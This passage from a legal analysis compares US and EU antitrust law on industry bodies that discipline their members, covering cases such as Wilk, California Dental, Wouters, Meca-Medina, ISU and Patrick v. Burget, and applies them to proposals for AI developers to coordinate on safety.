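2. The concern had to be objectively reasonable. The AMA failed here. It had plenty of material that called chiropractic unscientific, but it also had evidence that chiropractors treated some problems, such as back injuries, better than physicians did. The committee's members did not have open minds about that evidence.
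3. The concern had to be the AMA's dominant motive. The judge found that it was, although economic motives also played a part.
4. The AMA had to show that nothing less restrictive would have met the concern. It failed again, because it offered no evidence about alternatives such as educating the public.

The appeals court upheld the judgment against the AMA. As in the radial keratotomy case, it did not try to settle the medical dispute. Manion said that judges were not equipped to decide whether chiropractic was scientific. But they could decide whether the AMA's worry justified boycotting a profession licensed in all fifty states.

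It is doubtful that another defendant could rely on the patient-care defence. The chiropractors argued that three later Supreme Court decisions, including the one about the Indiana dentists, had implicitly rejected it. Manion conceded that these cases might cast doubt on the defence, but he did not have to decide the question because the AMA had lost anyway. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, according to the Antitrust Coalition for Consumer Choice in Health Care's *Comments on Proposed "Wilk Amendment" to H.R. 1304*. The defence is also hard to reconcile with what Stevens wrote about engineers and public safety, because it lets a court excuse proven harm to competition for the sake of patients.

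The AMA had a second argument that avoided this problem. It said that patients cannot judge the quality of medical care, so they may accept bad treatment or avoid good treatment for fear of fraud. The AMA claimed that keeping physicians away from chiropractors had given patients a reliable signal that physicians used only scientific methods. Manion found the argument "not unpersuasive in the abstract". But the AMA's economist had read no studies or patient surveys, and he testified that nobody could measure the effect. The trial judge dismissed his theory as speculation.

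### Why limits on advertising got a longer look

The argument about uninformed patients had more success nine years later. The California Dental Association had about 19,000 members, roughly three-quarters of the state's dentists, and its code prohibited false or misleading advertising. Local dental societies checked members' advertisements and could recommend changes. A dentist who refused to comply could be censured, suspended or expelled after a hearing. The FTC accused the association of using the code to block truthful advertisements, especially those that offered discounts or made claims about quality.

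An appeals court upheld the FTC's decision after a "quick look", a shortened rule of reason for agreements whose harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics. In *California Dental Ass'n v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this review was too brief. Justice Souter explained that patients know far less than dentists and cannot easily check claims about quality. They may not even be able to tell whether a filling failed because of poor work or because they bit on a hard walnut. Rules against unverifiable claims might therefore help competition, or have no effect on it.

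The association's rules on discounts could work similarly. They required detailed disclosures, which might discourage dentists from advertising across-the-board discounts, but the remaining discount advertisements would be more exact and easier to verify. Souter found this idea plausible, so the FTC could not presume it wrong, but he did not say that the benefit outweighed the loss. Justice Breyer and three others would have presumed that a ban on truthful, verifiable advertising was harmful and left the association to justify it.

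The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for a fuller examination without upholding the association's rules, and in 2000 the appeals court decided that the FTC had not proved its case. The different treatment of the two dental groups makes sense, because the Indiana dentists had withheld information that customers asked for, whereas the California association said it was filtering out claims that customers could not check. The California association's plausible theory only earned it a fuller examination of the facts, though, and the AMA's experience shows how such a theory can fail at that stage without evidence.

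### How a safety rule becomes an argument about competition

In *Alston*, the college sports association made both arguments. The Supreme Court refused to excuse its limits on athletes' pay on the basis of a social aim, the place of sport in higher education, just as it had refused the engineers. The association's argument that fans value amateur sport was more successful and preserved some of the limits.

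A body with a safety rule can make the same argument by describing how the rule helps buyers. Souter cited the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or defective used cars. Suppose buyers would pay $10,000 for a sound car and $4,000 for a lemon, half the cars are lemons, and nobody can tell which. Buyers will then offer no more than $7,000. If owners of sound cars won't sell for less than $8,000, only the lemons are left for sale. A rule that exposes lemons brings the sound cars back to the market, so buyers get more choice.

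A similar argument applies to promises about safety. If nobody checks them, a careless firm can make the same promises as a careful one. A body that checks lets the careful firm prove its claim, which gives firms a reason to compete on safety. Under either argument, the body has to show that the benefit is real, that buyers use the information, and that it has not restrained competition much more than it needed to.

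The approach has a serious limit, because it counts only safety that buyers want. A patient cares whether a filling lasts, but an AI developer's customer may care much less about a remote risk that the model will help someone attack a power grid, since most of the victims would be strangers. Protecting strangers is often the best reason for a safety rule, but Stevens said courts could not weigh that reason against a restraint.

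### Keeping a promise and slowing down together

An industry body could check whether each AI developer has followed its own safety framework and publish the answer, while each firm still writes its own framework and decides what to release and when. These checks would make published promises more credible and help to expose deception, which Stevens considered a proper subject for an ethics code. The case for such a rule under the rule of reason looks good, though not certain. A plaintiff could argue that customers ignore safety frameworks, that the FTC can already act against deceptive claims, or that firms will promise less once their rivals start checking. The defence would also be weaker if the members agreed on what each should promise or jointly refused to deal with a firm that broke its word.

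Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that AI developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits. He acknowledged that some coordination would need government support, possibly including antitrust waivers. The law firm Holland & Knight warned that courts could see an agreement to slow development as a restriction on output. If limiting output were its sole purpose, the agreement would be illegal per se, and the firm doubted that any safety justification would save it. The firm contrasted this with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

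The engineers' case supports that warning. The engineers said that competition would tempt them to cut corners, and supporters of a joint slowdown make a similar argument about a race between AI developers. The slowdown protects the public only if no developer can win customers by moving faster, so it works by suppressing competition. Any developer can lawfully slow down by itself, just as an engineer could refuse to quote a price. But if the danger comes from the race, one developer's pause will not remove it. A stronger safety argument for acting together therefore makes it clearer that the argument should be made to Congress.

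Amodei also suggested checkpoints: a model that shows a dangerous ability, such as hacking software without human help, would have to pass certain tests before the developer could continue. This falls between the two rules. A checkpoint resembles a product standard, since every firm that passes can go ahead, and most courts judge product standards under the rule of reason. It would be easier to defend if it tested for something buyers care about, such as whether a model can leak their data. If the members chose tests that nobody could pass for a year, the checkpoint would amount to a joint slowdown.

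### What antitrust experts said in November 2026

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competing AI firms would need special protection if they agreed that safety required them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The panelists could say that existing law already separates narrow, genuine safety cooperation from naked restraints, or that the risk is obvious enough to call for an exemption or official guidance.

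Most rejected an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned that industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another suggested that a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety within existing law. A third, who opposed any exemption, thought the developers had shown that their own incentives would not keep people safe, and wanted the government to regulate them in advance. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if firms coordinated without an exemption or guidance.

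The sharpest disagreement was over whether antitrust analysis can consider safety at all. One expert objected that the first option invited agencies and courts to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. The expert thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbade such balancing, that the agencies had no expertise in it, and that allowing it for safety would soon lead to allowing it for other social and economic goals. The expert preferred guidance, which an agency can amend or withdraw more easily than Congress can change a statute.

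The objection is legally correct if a court has to decide how much lost competition a safer model is worth. It does not apply to the panelists who trust the rule of reason, as long as they mean that a court should ask whether the cooperation helps buyers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce did not name the experts or say how many took each view, so its account is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view was. European courts can give public-interest aims more weight under the Wouters test.

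## What does EU law require of a body that disciplines its members?

EU law lets an industry body restrict competition to serve a public interest, such as honest legal advice or clean sport, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. American courts have refused to weigh such aims since *Professional Engineers*. The EU allowance does not cover restrictions by object, and a body that decides who may enter a market can impose such a restriction merely by giving itself too much discretion.

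### Lawyers who wanted to work with accountants

Every lawyer in the Netherlands belongs to the Dutch Bar, which has had the power to make binding rules for the profession since an act of 1952. In 1993 its delegates adopted a regulation that allowed lawyers to form partnerships with notaries, tax consultants and patent agents, but not with accountants.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2002), better known as *Wouters*, concerned two lawyers who wanted to join firms with ties to accountants. J.C.J. Wouters was a partner in Arthur Andersen's tax practice and planned to practise law in Rotterdam under its name. J.W. Savelbergh wanted to go into partnership with a subsidiary of Price Waterhouse in Amsterdam. The local bar boards refused both in July 1995, and the Bar's General Council dismissed their appeals. A Dutch court then held that competition law did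 not apply because the Bar was a public body that served a public interest.

The Court of Justice disagreed. Lawyers sell services for a fee and bear the financial risk, so competition law treats them as firms and the Bar as an association of firms. Only lawyers elected its governing bodies, and the act required little more of it than to make rules for the proper practice of the profession. The government could annul a rule that conflicted with the law or the public interest, but the Court still treated the rules as the Bar's own. A rule counts as a state measure, and so escapes Article 101, only if the state has defined the public-interest criteria and essential principles and has kept the power to make the final decision. An ordinary trade association can hardly ever show that its rules meet these conditions.

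The Court also found that the ban restricted competition, because clients who needed a lawyer and an accountant for the same deal could not get both from one firm. Luxembourg's government argued that the ban helped competition by keeping a few giant firms from absorbing the legal market. The Court accepted that this was a risk, since five firms dominated accountancy, but thought that measures less extreme than banning partnerships of every size could have prevented it.

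The ban could still fall outside Article 101, and the reasoning the Court used to decide this became the Wouters test.

1. Judges look at the context in which the body made its rule, and especially at the rule's aims. The Bar wanted lawyers to be independent, to avoid conflicts of interest and to keep their clients' secrets.
2. They ask whether the restriction of competition is inherent in pursuing those aims. Dutch accountants certified their clients' accounts for the benefit of outsiders and had no comparable duty of secrecy. A lawyer who belonged to the same firm might not be able to advise a client independently and in confidence.
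3. They check that the restriction goes no further than necessary. Some other member states allowed such partnerships, but the Court said that the Bar could still conclude that nothing milder would work under Dutch rules.

The Bar won because it "could reasonably have considered" the ban necessary. This standard left the Bar a good deal of room to judge the risk itself, and the judges did not ask for evidence that any mixed firm had betrayed a client.

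The Court has since become stricter. By 2023 it required the association to show that it has a legitimate aim, that its methods are genuinely necessary, and that they restrict competition no more than needed. A body that relies on the Wouters test today therefore needs evidence for its rule, or at least a record of why it rejected milder ones.

### Two swimmers and the size of a penalty

David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen finished first and second in a long-distance swimming World Cup race in Brazil in January 1999. Both tested positive for nandrolone, an anabolic steroid. The human body makes small amounts of it, so the sporting authorities counted it as doping only above 2 nanograms per millilitre of urine. Meca-Medina had 9.7 and Majcen 3.9. The international swimming federation suspended them for four years, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne confirmed the ban.

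In January 2000, experiments showed that eating certain foods, such as boar meat, could push the body's own production over the limit. The federation agreed to reopen the case, and the arbitrators halved the ban. The swimmers then complained to the European Commission that the limit was an unscientific agreement between the International Olympic Committee and its 27 accredited laboratories. The Commission rejected the complaint. The EU's lower court upheld that decision on the ground that doping rules concern only sport, not economic activity.

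In *Meca-Medina and Majcen v Commission* (2006), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a purely sporting rule may still have to satisfy competition law, because it governs people who compete for a living. An industry body presumably could not avoid competition law by calling its rule purely technical or ethical.

The Court then applied the Wouters test and added explicitly that the restriction must be proportionate to its aim. Some penalty is inherent in any doping ban, since the ban could not be enforced without one. But an unjustified penalty can exclude an athlete from competitions, which harms competition between athletes. The rules could be excessive in where they drew the line between guilt and innocence or in the severity of the punishment.

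The swimmers lost on the first point. Studies available at the time had found average natural levels 20 times lower than the limit, and the highest level observed was nearly a third below it. One expert had warned about boar meat in 1993, but most scientists had not confirmed the risk when the authorities punished the swimmers in 1999. The Court would not judge the limit by later discoveries. A body that enforces safety rules in a field where the science is new should therefore be able to defend a threshold that turns out to be wrong, if the threshold fitted what was known at the time.

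The swimmers had not argued that their suspensions were too long, so the Court did not decide whether two or four years was proportionate. The judgment establishes that a penalty's severity affects its legality but gives little guidance on when a penalty is excessive.

### A body that regulates its own rivals

The Dutch Bar regulated lawyers and the Olympic committee regulated swimmers, but some bodies also regulate firms that want to compete with them. In 2008 the Court considered a Greek motoring club that organised motorcycle races and had a say in whether others could do so. It held that a dominant firm cannot lawfully have such a power unless restrictions, obligations and review prevent abuse.

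The Portuguese accountants' case, *Ordem dos Técnicos Oficiais de Contas* (2013), extended the idea to associations. Accountants in Portugal had to belong to the Ordem (OTOC), a professional body that required them to earn training credits each year and also sold training. It reserved the shorter courses, which accounted for part of the compulsory credits, for itself. Other providers could offer longer courses, but only after OTOC had registered them and approved their sessions, for which it charged fees. OTOC's own courses needed no such approval.

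The law required OTOC to set up compulsory training, but the Court held that Article 101 still applied to its rules. The rules would restrict competition if they eliminated it in a substantial part of the training market, to OTOC's benefit, and discriminated against OTOC's competitors in the rest. The Court left the Portuguese court to check whether they did. Compulsory training was a legitimate aim, but OTOC could have pursued it by holding every provider, including itself, to the same published criteria.

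### The skaters' lifetime ban

The International Skating Union (ISU), whose members are the national federations, governs figure skating and speed skating worldwide. It also earns money by staging events such as the world championships. Anyone else who wanted to hold an international competition needed its approval. Under its 2014 rules, a skater who took part in an unapproved event faced a lifetime ban from every ISU competition.

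Under the approval system described in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *International Skating Union v Commission* (2023), outside organisers had to apply six months ahead, while the ISU's own members had to apply three months ahead. Outside organisers had to give the ISU, a competitor, their business plan, budget and details of prizes and television coverage. The ISU could ask for more information and refuse an application on the basis of its own basic objectives. One stated purpose of the eligibility rule was "adequate protection of the economic and other interests of the ISU".

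Two Dutch speed skaters, Mark Tuitert and Niels Kerstholt, complained to the Commission in June 2014. The ISU softened its rules in 2016, replacing a reference to economic interests with one to ethical values and introducing graduated penalties. According to Court of Justice papers, these ranged from a warning for a first infringement to a life ban for a very serious one, with bans of up to 5 years for taking part through negligence and up to 10 years for doing so deliberately. In December 2017 the Commission still decided that both versions of the rules broke Article 101, and the Court's Grand Chamber upheld that finding.

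The judges began with the conflict of interest that arises when an organisation sells events and also decides who else may sell them. Such an organisation can turn rivals away or favour its own events. It may hold this power only within the limits the judgment sets out.

- The criteria for approval must be transparent, clear and precise, and the body must publish them before it uses them.
- The criteria must not discriminate. They must not hold outsiders to different requirements from the body's own, or to identical ones that an outsider could hardly ever meet.
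- Sanctions must be objective and proportionate, taking account of the nature, duration and severity of the particular infringement.
- Those affected must be able to obtain an effective review of the decision.
- The procedure must also be transparent and fair, for instance in its time limits, so that delay does not keep competitors out.

The ISU failed several of these requirements. Its criteria were not tied to any specific, verifiable aim and left it with discretion, and nothing ensured that its penalties would be proportionate. The revised scale was still very harsh, because a ten-year ban lasts for most or all of a speed skater's career.

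### Why the rules were a restriction by object

The ISU objected that its rules might be used fairly, so the Commission had condemned only the possibility of abuse. The Court answered that the possibility was enough, because rules without proper limits let the ISU decide how much competition there would be in its own market and on what terms. The ISU could shut out an equally efficient organiser, and skaters would then lose the chance to race in new kinds of event and spectators the chance to watch them.

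As with any restriction by object, the Commission did not have to prove that this had happened. Neither the ISU's good intentions nor its evidence about the rules' actual effects mattered.

The ISU therefore could not rely on the Wouters test. The test excuses a rule whose restrictive effects are inherent in pursuing a legitimate aim. The Court held that it cannot excuse conduct harmful enough to be a restriction by object, so judges must first decide whether the conduct falls into that category. The ISU had refused to approve a planned event in Dubai and said it was enforcing its ban on betting. That is a respectable aim, but the Court called it irrelevant, even if the ISU could prove it.

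A body in this position can rely only on the exemption in Article 101(3). The Commission found that the ISU's rules did not qualify, and the ISU did not contest this finding on appeal.

The ruling's reach beyond bodies that do business themselves is not entirely clear. The Court framed its conclusion around an association that is active in the market it controls. But it also said that limits are necessary when the power comes from a decision by an association of firms, and "all the more so" if the association also trades in that market. That phrase suggests that the ruling can also cover an association that sells nothing, if its members compete with the firms it judges. The reasoning about conflicts of interest seems to apply equally, because the members have the same motive to keep a rival out.

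Associations may still punish people after the ruling. The Court repeated that sports bodies may adopt rules and enforce them with sanctions, and it cited the swimmers' case with approval. A body with published standards, graduated penalties and an independent appeal can therefore still rely on the Wouters test, unless its rule is a disguised way of fixing prices or excluding competitors.

### Arbitration outside the reach of EU courts

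A skater who wanted to challenge a ban had to go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Its awards could be appealed only to the Swiss federal supreme court, which does not check them against EU competition law. The Commission thought that this reinforced the ISU's infringement, although it did not treat arbitration as an infringement in itself. The EU's lower court disagreed that the arbitration rules reinforced the infringement. It accepted that sport may need a single specialised tribunal that decides quickly and uniformly, and pointed out that skaters could still sue for damages or complain to a competition authority.

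The Court of Justice sided with the Commission. People may agree to arbitrate, and courts may review the result only lightly. But the review must cover Article 101 and Article 102, which forbids the abuse of a dominant position, especially when a powerful body has in practice imposed the arbitration on the other side. The reviewing court must also be able to refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice, which a Swiss court cannot do. According to the official summary, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *International Skating Union v European Commission* (2023), damages claims and complaints can supplement such a review but cannot make up for its absence. Damages some years later are a poor substitute for lifting a ban during an athlete's best years.

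The skaters also questioned whether the arbitrators were independent of the sports federations, but they raised this too late for the Court to consider it. An industry body can therefore use arbitration, but it would face less legal risk if it chose a seat inside the EU, where the courts can set aside an award that breaches competition law.

In August 2025 the Court went further in a dispute between FIFA, world football's governing body, and the Belgian club RFC Seraing. It held that national courts may not treat a sports arbitration award as final unless a court that can refer questions to the Court of Justice has checked it against the fundamental rules of EU law. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has moved in a similar direction. *The ECtHR's Final Ruling in Semenya v Switzerland* describes the stringent standard that court's Grand Chamber has set for national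 courts that hear appeals from sports arbitration.

### Certified cranes

A body can also exclude firms without ruling on each one, by telling its members to deal only with firms it has certified. The Dutch crane-hire federation, FNK, and a certification foundation, SCK, did this in the 1990s. SCK inspected crane-hire firms and certified those that met its requirements. Crane-hire firms often rent extra machines from each other when busy, and SCK forbade certified firms to rent from uncertified ones.

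The Commission found that the ban infringed what is now Article 101, and the EU's lower court upheld this in *SCK and FNK v Commission* (1997). The problem was the ban rather than certification itself, because the ban took work away from uncertified firms and made it harder for them, particularly those from other countries, to enter the market. The court accepted that a system with such a ban would at least have to be open to every qualified firm and recognise equivalent guarantees from other systems. SCK's system was not sufficiently open and did not recognise such guarantees.

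SCK argued that the ban kept standards high. The court replied that checking whether firms obey the law is normally the state's job, and that private bodies may take it over only if the authorities entrust it to them. The US Supreme Court had made a similar objection to the dressmakers' tribunals in 1941. The European court did not forbid private bodies to offer quality checks that go beyond the legal minimum, but it saw little evidence that SCK's checks added enough to the existing ones to justify closing the market to everyone else.

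### Judgments since the skating case

In two judgments of January 2024, the Court confirmed that professional bodies cannot use the Wouters test to defend price rules. The cases concerned minimum fees set by Bulgaria's Supreme Bar Council and fee guidance from Lithuania's chamber of notaries. The Court treated both as restrictions by object, so it did not matter whether they also protected the quality of legal services.

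The best-known judgment of that year concerned football. The French midfielder Lassana Diarra left Lokomotiv Moscow in 2014, before his contract ended. According to Sidley's *Aspects of FIFA player transfer rules deemed anticompetitive* (2024), he was ordered to pay the club €10 million. FIFA temporarily suspended him, and he could not register to play in another league without an international transfer certificate.

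FIFA's rules also affected any club that wanted to hire such a player. The new club could have to help pay the compensation, and White & Case's *ECJ decision in the Diarra case* notes that the player and the club could face additional sporting sanctions. The headnote in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-650/22, FIFA* (2024) mentions one of these, a ban on registering other players. A sensible club would therefore avoid hiring him until the dispute was over.

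The Court held on 4 October 2024 that the rules restricted competition by object. According to Sidley, the Court likened them to an agreement among employers not to poach each other's staff. According to the analysis published by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the rules also heavily favoured clubs over players and went further than necessary to protect the integrity of competitions.

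The judgment matters for discipline because the sanctions reached third parties. FIFA punished a player who broke his contract and also threatened whoever employed him next, as the dressmakers' guild had threatened shops that stocked copies. A body may have good reasons to enforce its members' contracts, but penalising outsiders for dealing with the offender is much harder to defend.

A post on the blog EU Law Analysis points out that such rules could be exempted only under Article 101(3) and that the judgment does not cite *Meca-Medina*. The post reads *Meca-Medina* as excusing restrictions by object as well as by effect, and takes the omission as a sign that the Court has abandoned the case. That seems right for restrictions by object. But less than a year earlier, the Court had endorsed *Meca-Medina*, which concerned anti-doping rules, as an example of rules that restrict competition only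 by effect, so the case still protects disciplinary rules of that kind.

### Standards and advance guidance

Much of what industry bodies do is closer to writing standards than to running a sport. Under the Commission's Horizontal Guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, a standard will normally not restrict competition if it meets four conditions.

1. Participation in writing the standard is unrestricted.
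2. The procedure for adopting it is transparent.
3. Nobody has an obligation to comply with it.
4. Firms can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The third condition is hard to meet for a body that disciplines its members, because punishing a firm for missing a standard implies that it had to comply. Such a body loses the safe harbour but is not automatically in breach. The Commission would look at the actual effects, including how much of the market the members cover and whether they remain free to use other standards. A body could stay closer to the safe harbour by letting firms choose whether to adopt the standard and only withdrawing its label from those that claimed to comply but did not.

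The Guidelines are much stricter when an association of manufacturers sets a standard and presses other firms not to sell products that fail it. The Commission regards this as a restriction by object.

The 2023 revision also added a chapter on sustainability agreements, with a separate safe harbour for standards on matters such as pollution or animal welfare. Among other conditions, the procedure must be open, firms must not be forced to take part, and members must be free to go beyond the standard. The members must also have a combined market share of 20% or less, or else avoid significantly raising prices or reducing quality.

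An association that remains unsure has few ways to find out in advance. When the Court decided *Wouters*, associations could still notify the Commission of their agreements and ask for an exemption. Regulation 1/2003 ended that system in May 2004, and firms have had to assess their own agreements since. The Commission can still issue a guidance letter on a new or unresolved question if it thinks this worthwhile, and in 2022 it relaxed its conditions for doing so. In July 2025 it issued two letters, one about port operators' plans for electric container-handling equipment and the other about carmakers who wanted to negotiate patent licences jointly. These letters do not bind the courts or the national authorities, but the Commission would not normally fine a firm that relied on one in good faith.

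### Who pays a fine on an association

The Commission did not fine the ISU. The decision was the first of its type against a sports federation (Van Bael & Bellis, 2024). The Commission ordered the ISU to adopt objective criteria for approvals, suitable procedures for sanctions and a better system of review, and threatened periodic penalty payments if it did not. The law is much clearer now, so a body that breaks the same rules would have less claim to leniency.

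Under Regulation 1/2003, the members' turnover can set the ceiling on an association's fine. If an association has an income of €3 million and its members in the affected market have a combined turnover of €50 billion, using the members' turnover raises the ceiling from €300,000 to €5 billion. Actual fines depend on the seriousness and length of the offence and are usually far below the ceiling, but they can still exceed what the association could pay.

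If the association cannot pay, the regulation sets out who must.

1. The association has to call on its members for contributions.
2. If they do not contribute enough in time, the Commission can demand the money from any firm whose representatives sat on the decision-making body concerned.
3. If that is still not enough, it can turn to the other members that were active in the affected market.

No firm has to pay more than 10% of its own turnover. A firm pays nothing if it shows that it did not carry out the decision and either did not know of it or actively distanced itself from it before the investigation began. Besides recording its objection in the minutes, a company that votes against an unlawful sanction should therefore refuse to apply it and tell the others so.

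In the Lithuanian notaries' case, the national authority had fined both the chamber and the individual notaries on its presidium. The Court held that an authority may not fine members of a governing body individually if the association alone committed the infringement. Those members may still have to contribute if the chamber can't pay its fine.

### How the result differs from US law

| | United States | European Union |
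|---|---|---|
| Public-interest aim | Courts do not weigh it against lost competition | It can excuse a restriction under the Wouters test, but not a restriction by object |
| Milder alternatives | The plaintiff must show that a substantially less restrictive rule would work | The association must show that its rule is necessary |
| Unfair procedure | Does not make an expulsion unlawful by itself | Can make a power to control market access a restriction by object |
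| Size of the penalty | Matters through its effect on competition | Must be proportionate to the infringement |
| Money at stake | Treble damages, which one member may have to pay alone | Fines based on members' turnover, and single damages that the liable firms share |

US and EU law would often lead to the same outcome. The engineers who banned competitive bidding would probably have lost in Europe as well, since their ban resembles the Bulgarian minimum fees. The office-supply cooperative that expelled Pacific Stationery might have won in both places. In 1994 the Court of Justice allowed a Danish farm-supply cooperative to bar its members from joining rival cooperatives, as long as the restriction was limited to what the cooperative needed to work properly and keep its bargaining power.

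EU and US law differ most over rules that protect people who are not customers, which are hard to defend in the United States. In *Wouters*, the Court accepted that the Bar's aim included the sound administration of justice as well as clients' interests. The sound administration of justice also serves the opposing party in a lawsuit, who is not the lawyer's client and may be worse off if the client's secrets stay safe.

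## Which US laws and clearances protect industry bodies from antitrust suits?

American law protects some industry bodies that judge their members, but always on conditions, such as following open procedures, giving the accused a fair hearing, or answering to a public official who can overrule them. Congress and the enforcement agencies have been readier to protect the exchange of information about threats such as computer attacks. Much of the protection that lawmakers and officials offered AI developers in 2026 was for this kind of information sharing.

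### Standards bodies that give notice

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 partly addressed Justice Powell's complaint about the size of the judgment in *Hydrolevel*. Under the act, courts must judge an organisation's standards work under the rule of reason rather than as illegal per se. If the organisation has notified the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff recovers the actual loss plus interest and costs, not three times the loss. A plaintiff who sues frivolously or in bad faith may have to pay the organisation's legal fees.

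To give notice, the organisation has 90 days from starting work on a standard to send both agencies its name, its address and documents showing the nature and scope of the work. Qualifying is harder, because the act covers only organisations whose procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A trade association that writes a rule in closed meetings would probably not qualify.

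The act can cover a finding on whether something meets a standard, because its definition of standards work includes interpreting a standard and using it to check conformity. It would probably cover a decision like the American Petroleum Institute's refusal to license an oil-well rod, if the Institute had given notice. But the finding must apply a consensus standard, and a promise that each firm writes for itself, such as a safety framework, is not one. The definition also does not mention penalties, so relying on the act to defend a fine or a joint refusal to deal would be risky.

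The companies that take part get much less protection. The act excludes participants from its definition of a standards organisation, and a company still faces treble damages if it sends an employee to a committee and stands to benefit directly from the committee's work. If Hydrolevel's claim arose today and a jury again put the loss at $1.1 million, ASME would owe that amount, before any deduction for settlements, provided it had qualified under the act and given notice. McDonnell & Miller, whose vice president sat on the subcommittee, would still face $3.3 million.

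The 2004 act amended an older statute, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. This statute does protect the companies themselves. Courts judge their joint work under the rule of reason whether or not they notify the agencies, and companies that notify within 90 days of signing a written agreement are liable only for single damages. The protected work includes experiments, testing and the exchange of research results, but not agreements about how members market their products, beyond what the venture requires.

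AI developers could therefore use the older statute to develop better safety tests together, but it would not cover a ruling that one of them had broken a promise, since that is not research. The statute also fits security cooperation poorly, because researchers who need to warn each other quickly will often have no formal contract to notify, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the statute's protection for agreements to slow development as only partial.

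### Surgeons who judged a competitor

Congress went much further for doctors after a dispute in Astoria, Oregon, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988). Timothy Patrick, a surgeon, turned down a partnership at the Astoria Clinic in 1973 and opened a competing practice. Most of the staff at the town's only hospital were partners or employees of the Clinic. They referred almost no patients to him, and sometimes sent patients to surgeons 50 miles away instead.

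In 1981 a Clinic surgeon asked the hospital to review Patrick's right to work there. A committee recommended ending it, and Patrick demanded a hearing. A Clinic partner who had complained about him two years earlier chaired the hearing panel, and the panel members refused to testify about their possible bias. Patrick resigned before they reached a decision. He sued the Clinic's partners, and a jury awarded him $650,000, which the judge tripled.

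The appeals court found substantial evidence that the doctors had acted in bad faith, but it still held them immune because Oregon law required hospitals to review their doctors' work. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Private parties can share a state's immunity from antitrust law only if state officials have the power to review their particular decisions and use it to overturn those that conflict with state policy. No Oregon official reviewed decisions about hospital privileges in this way. The health department, for example, could check that a hospital had a review procedure but could not overturn the hospital's decisions.

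The Clinic's doctors also argued that few physicians would judge their colleagues if they risked treble damages. Justice Marshall told them to take this argument to Congress, which had in fact already accepted it. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 came too late for the Astoria doctors, but it now protects hospitals, medical societies and the people who serve on their review committees from damages under both federal and state law. To qualify, they must have acted:

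1. in the reasonable belief that they were furthering the quality of care
2. after a reasonable effort to find out the facts
3. after giving the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or another procedure that was fair in the circumstances
4. in the reasonable belief that the facts justified the action.

Courts presume that a review met these conditions, so the doctor has to prove that it did not. The act also describes a hearing that always counts as adequate. In such a hearing, the doctor gets at least 30 days' notice and may bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. The people who decide must not be in direct economic competition with the doctor, and they must give written reasons. When a patient is in imminent danger, the hospital may suspend the doctor first and hold the hearing later. This settles, for medicine, Justice Stewart's question in *Silver* about what a body should do when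 it can't wait for a hearing.

The Health Care Quality Improvement Act's protection has limits, but it covers both the finding against a doctor and the sanction, including expulsion from a medical society. In return, the hospital or society must report serious sanctions to a national data bank that hospitals check before they take on a doctor.

- It blocks only damages. The doctor can still ask a court to reverse the decision, and federal and state officials can still sue.
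- It covers judgments about competence or professional conduct that could affect patients, not disputes over fees or advertising.
- A medical society loses the protection for five years if the FTC or a court finds that it has restrained competition among practitioners.

A surgeon in Patrick's position might lose today. Courts usually ask whether the reviewers' belief was objectively reasonable, so a jealous competitor who finds a real fault can still be immune. The Astoria hearing would have had trouble meeting the third condition because a competitor chaired the panel, but a hospital can avoid that problem by bringing in surgeons from another town. Congress in effect accepted that some reviewers would have bad motives, as long as the procedure was fair and the facts supported the result.

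The act applies only to health care, but it is the clearest American example of a law that lets members of a profession judge and punish each other.

### Boards that act for a state

States also give official powers to boards of practitioners, which license and discipline their own competitors. *Patrick* left unclear whether these boards needed supervision as private hospitals did, because they were formally part of the state.

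North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling people who whitened teeth in salons and shopping malls to stop, and warning them that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. State law did not specify whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry. Because of the letters, salons in the state stopped offering the service.

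In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a state board with a controlling number of decision-makers who work in the occupation it regulates has state-action immunity from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions and not just the procedure, must have the power to veto or change them, and must not compete in the same market. The state must actually use its power to supervise. The FTC had challenged the dental board's letters telling non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. North Carolina had not supervised the letters, so the board had no immunity.

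The three dissenters thought a state agency remained one regardless of who sat on it. They also predicted trouble over what counts as a controlling number, which the majority did not define. The ruling changes little for private industry bodies, because *Patrick* already required supervision. A private body can get state-action immunity for its findings and sanctions only if the state has a clear policy of replacing competition with regulation and an official reviews the individual rulings, so a governor's general praise for its work would not be enough.

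### Bodies that answer to a federal regulator

Federal supervision can also give an industry body immunity, even if Congress never mentions antitrust law. The New York Stock Exchange failed to get immunity in *Silver* because no regulator could review how it treated a particular dealer. Twelve years later, it won immunity in a case about prices.

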